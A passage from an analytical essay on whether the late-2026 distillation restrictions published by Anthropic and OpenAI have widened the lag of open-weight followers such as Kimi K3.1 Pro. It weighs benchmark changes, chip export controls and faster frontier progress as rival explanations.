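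Substitutes for frontier teachers are also weaker in areas where frontier models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. If an open-weight model cannot solve a problem, it cannot provide a solution to learn from, however many attempts a developer can afford.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Anthropic published its *Distillation defenses* on 12 October 2026 and OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, according to the reading list for a podcast by Lambert and Brand. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how either affected followers' models.

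It is too early to expect a visible effect. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, so it must have collected most of its training data beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that a training run takes roughly three months, so the first models trained entirely after 12 October would appear in January 2027 at the earliest. The effect could stay hidden for longer if developers train on old answers they have stored.

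Recent scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index don't show that the gap between followers and frontier models grew after the restrictions, because the index itself changed. On the current version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. As 祁 reports, Kimi ranks twelfth, although the same model ranked fourth on the previous version. Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in late October by adding private tests and realistic engineering and research tasks, which may well reveal a real gap that the old tests missed.

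Raschka's figures can mislead in a similar way, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December, and no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime.

Forecasts of the damage also combine several causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, citing both the crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips. Nine months is only two months longer than the average gap since 2023 and well within the range Epoch AI has observed, so a gap of that size would be poor evidence that the restrictions had worked.

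New American limits on renting chips abroad came at about the same time, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. The leaders may also be accelerating, and that alone could leave followers further behind. According to 祁, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because Anthropic uses AI in its own research.

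Comparing developers could separate some of these causes. American developers of open-weight models also face the restrictions on distillation, but they can still buy chips. Suppose that over the next year their average lag grew from six months to seven, while the lag of independent Chinese developers grew from three months to six. If both groups had relied equally on closed models, the lost teachers and the faster frontier could explain at most about one month of the Chinese increase, and the other two months would suggest limited access to chips. If Chinese developers had relied more on closed models, as Anthropic's allegations imply, some of those two months would also be due to the lost teachers. Researchers would need to know how much each developer had used closed models before October 2026, and the companies that sell access to those models have the records.
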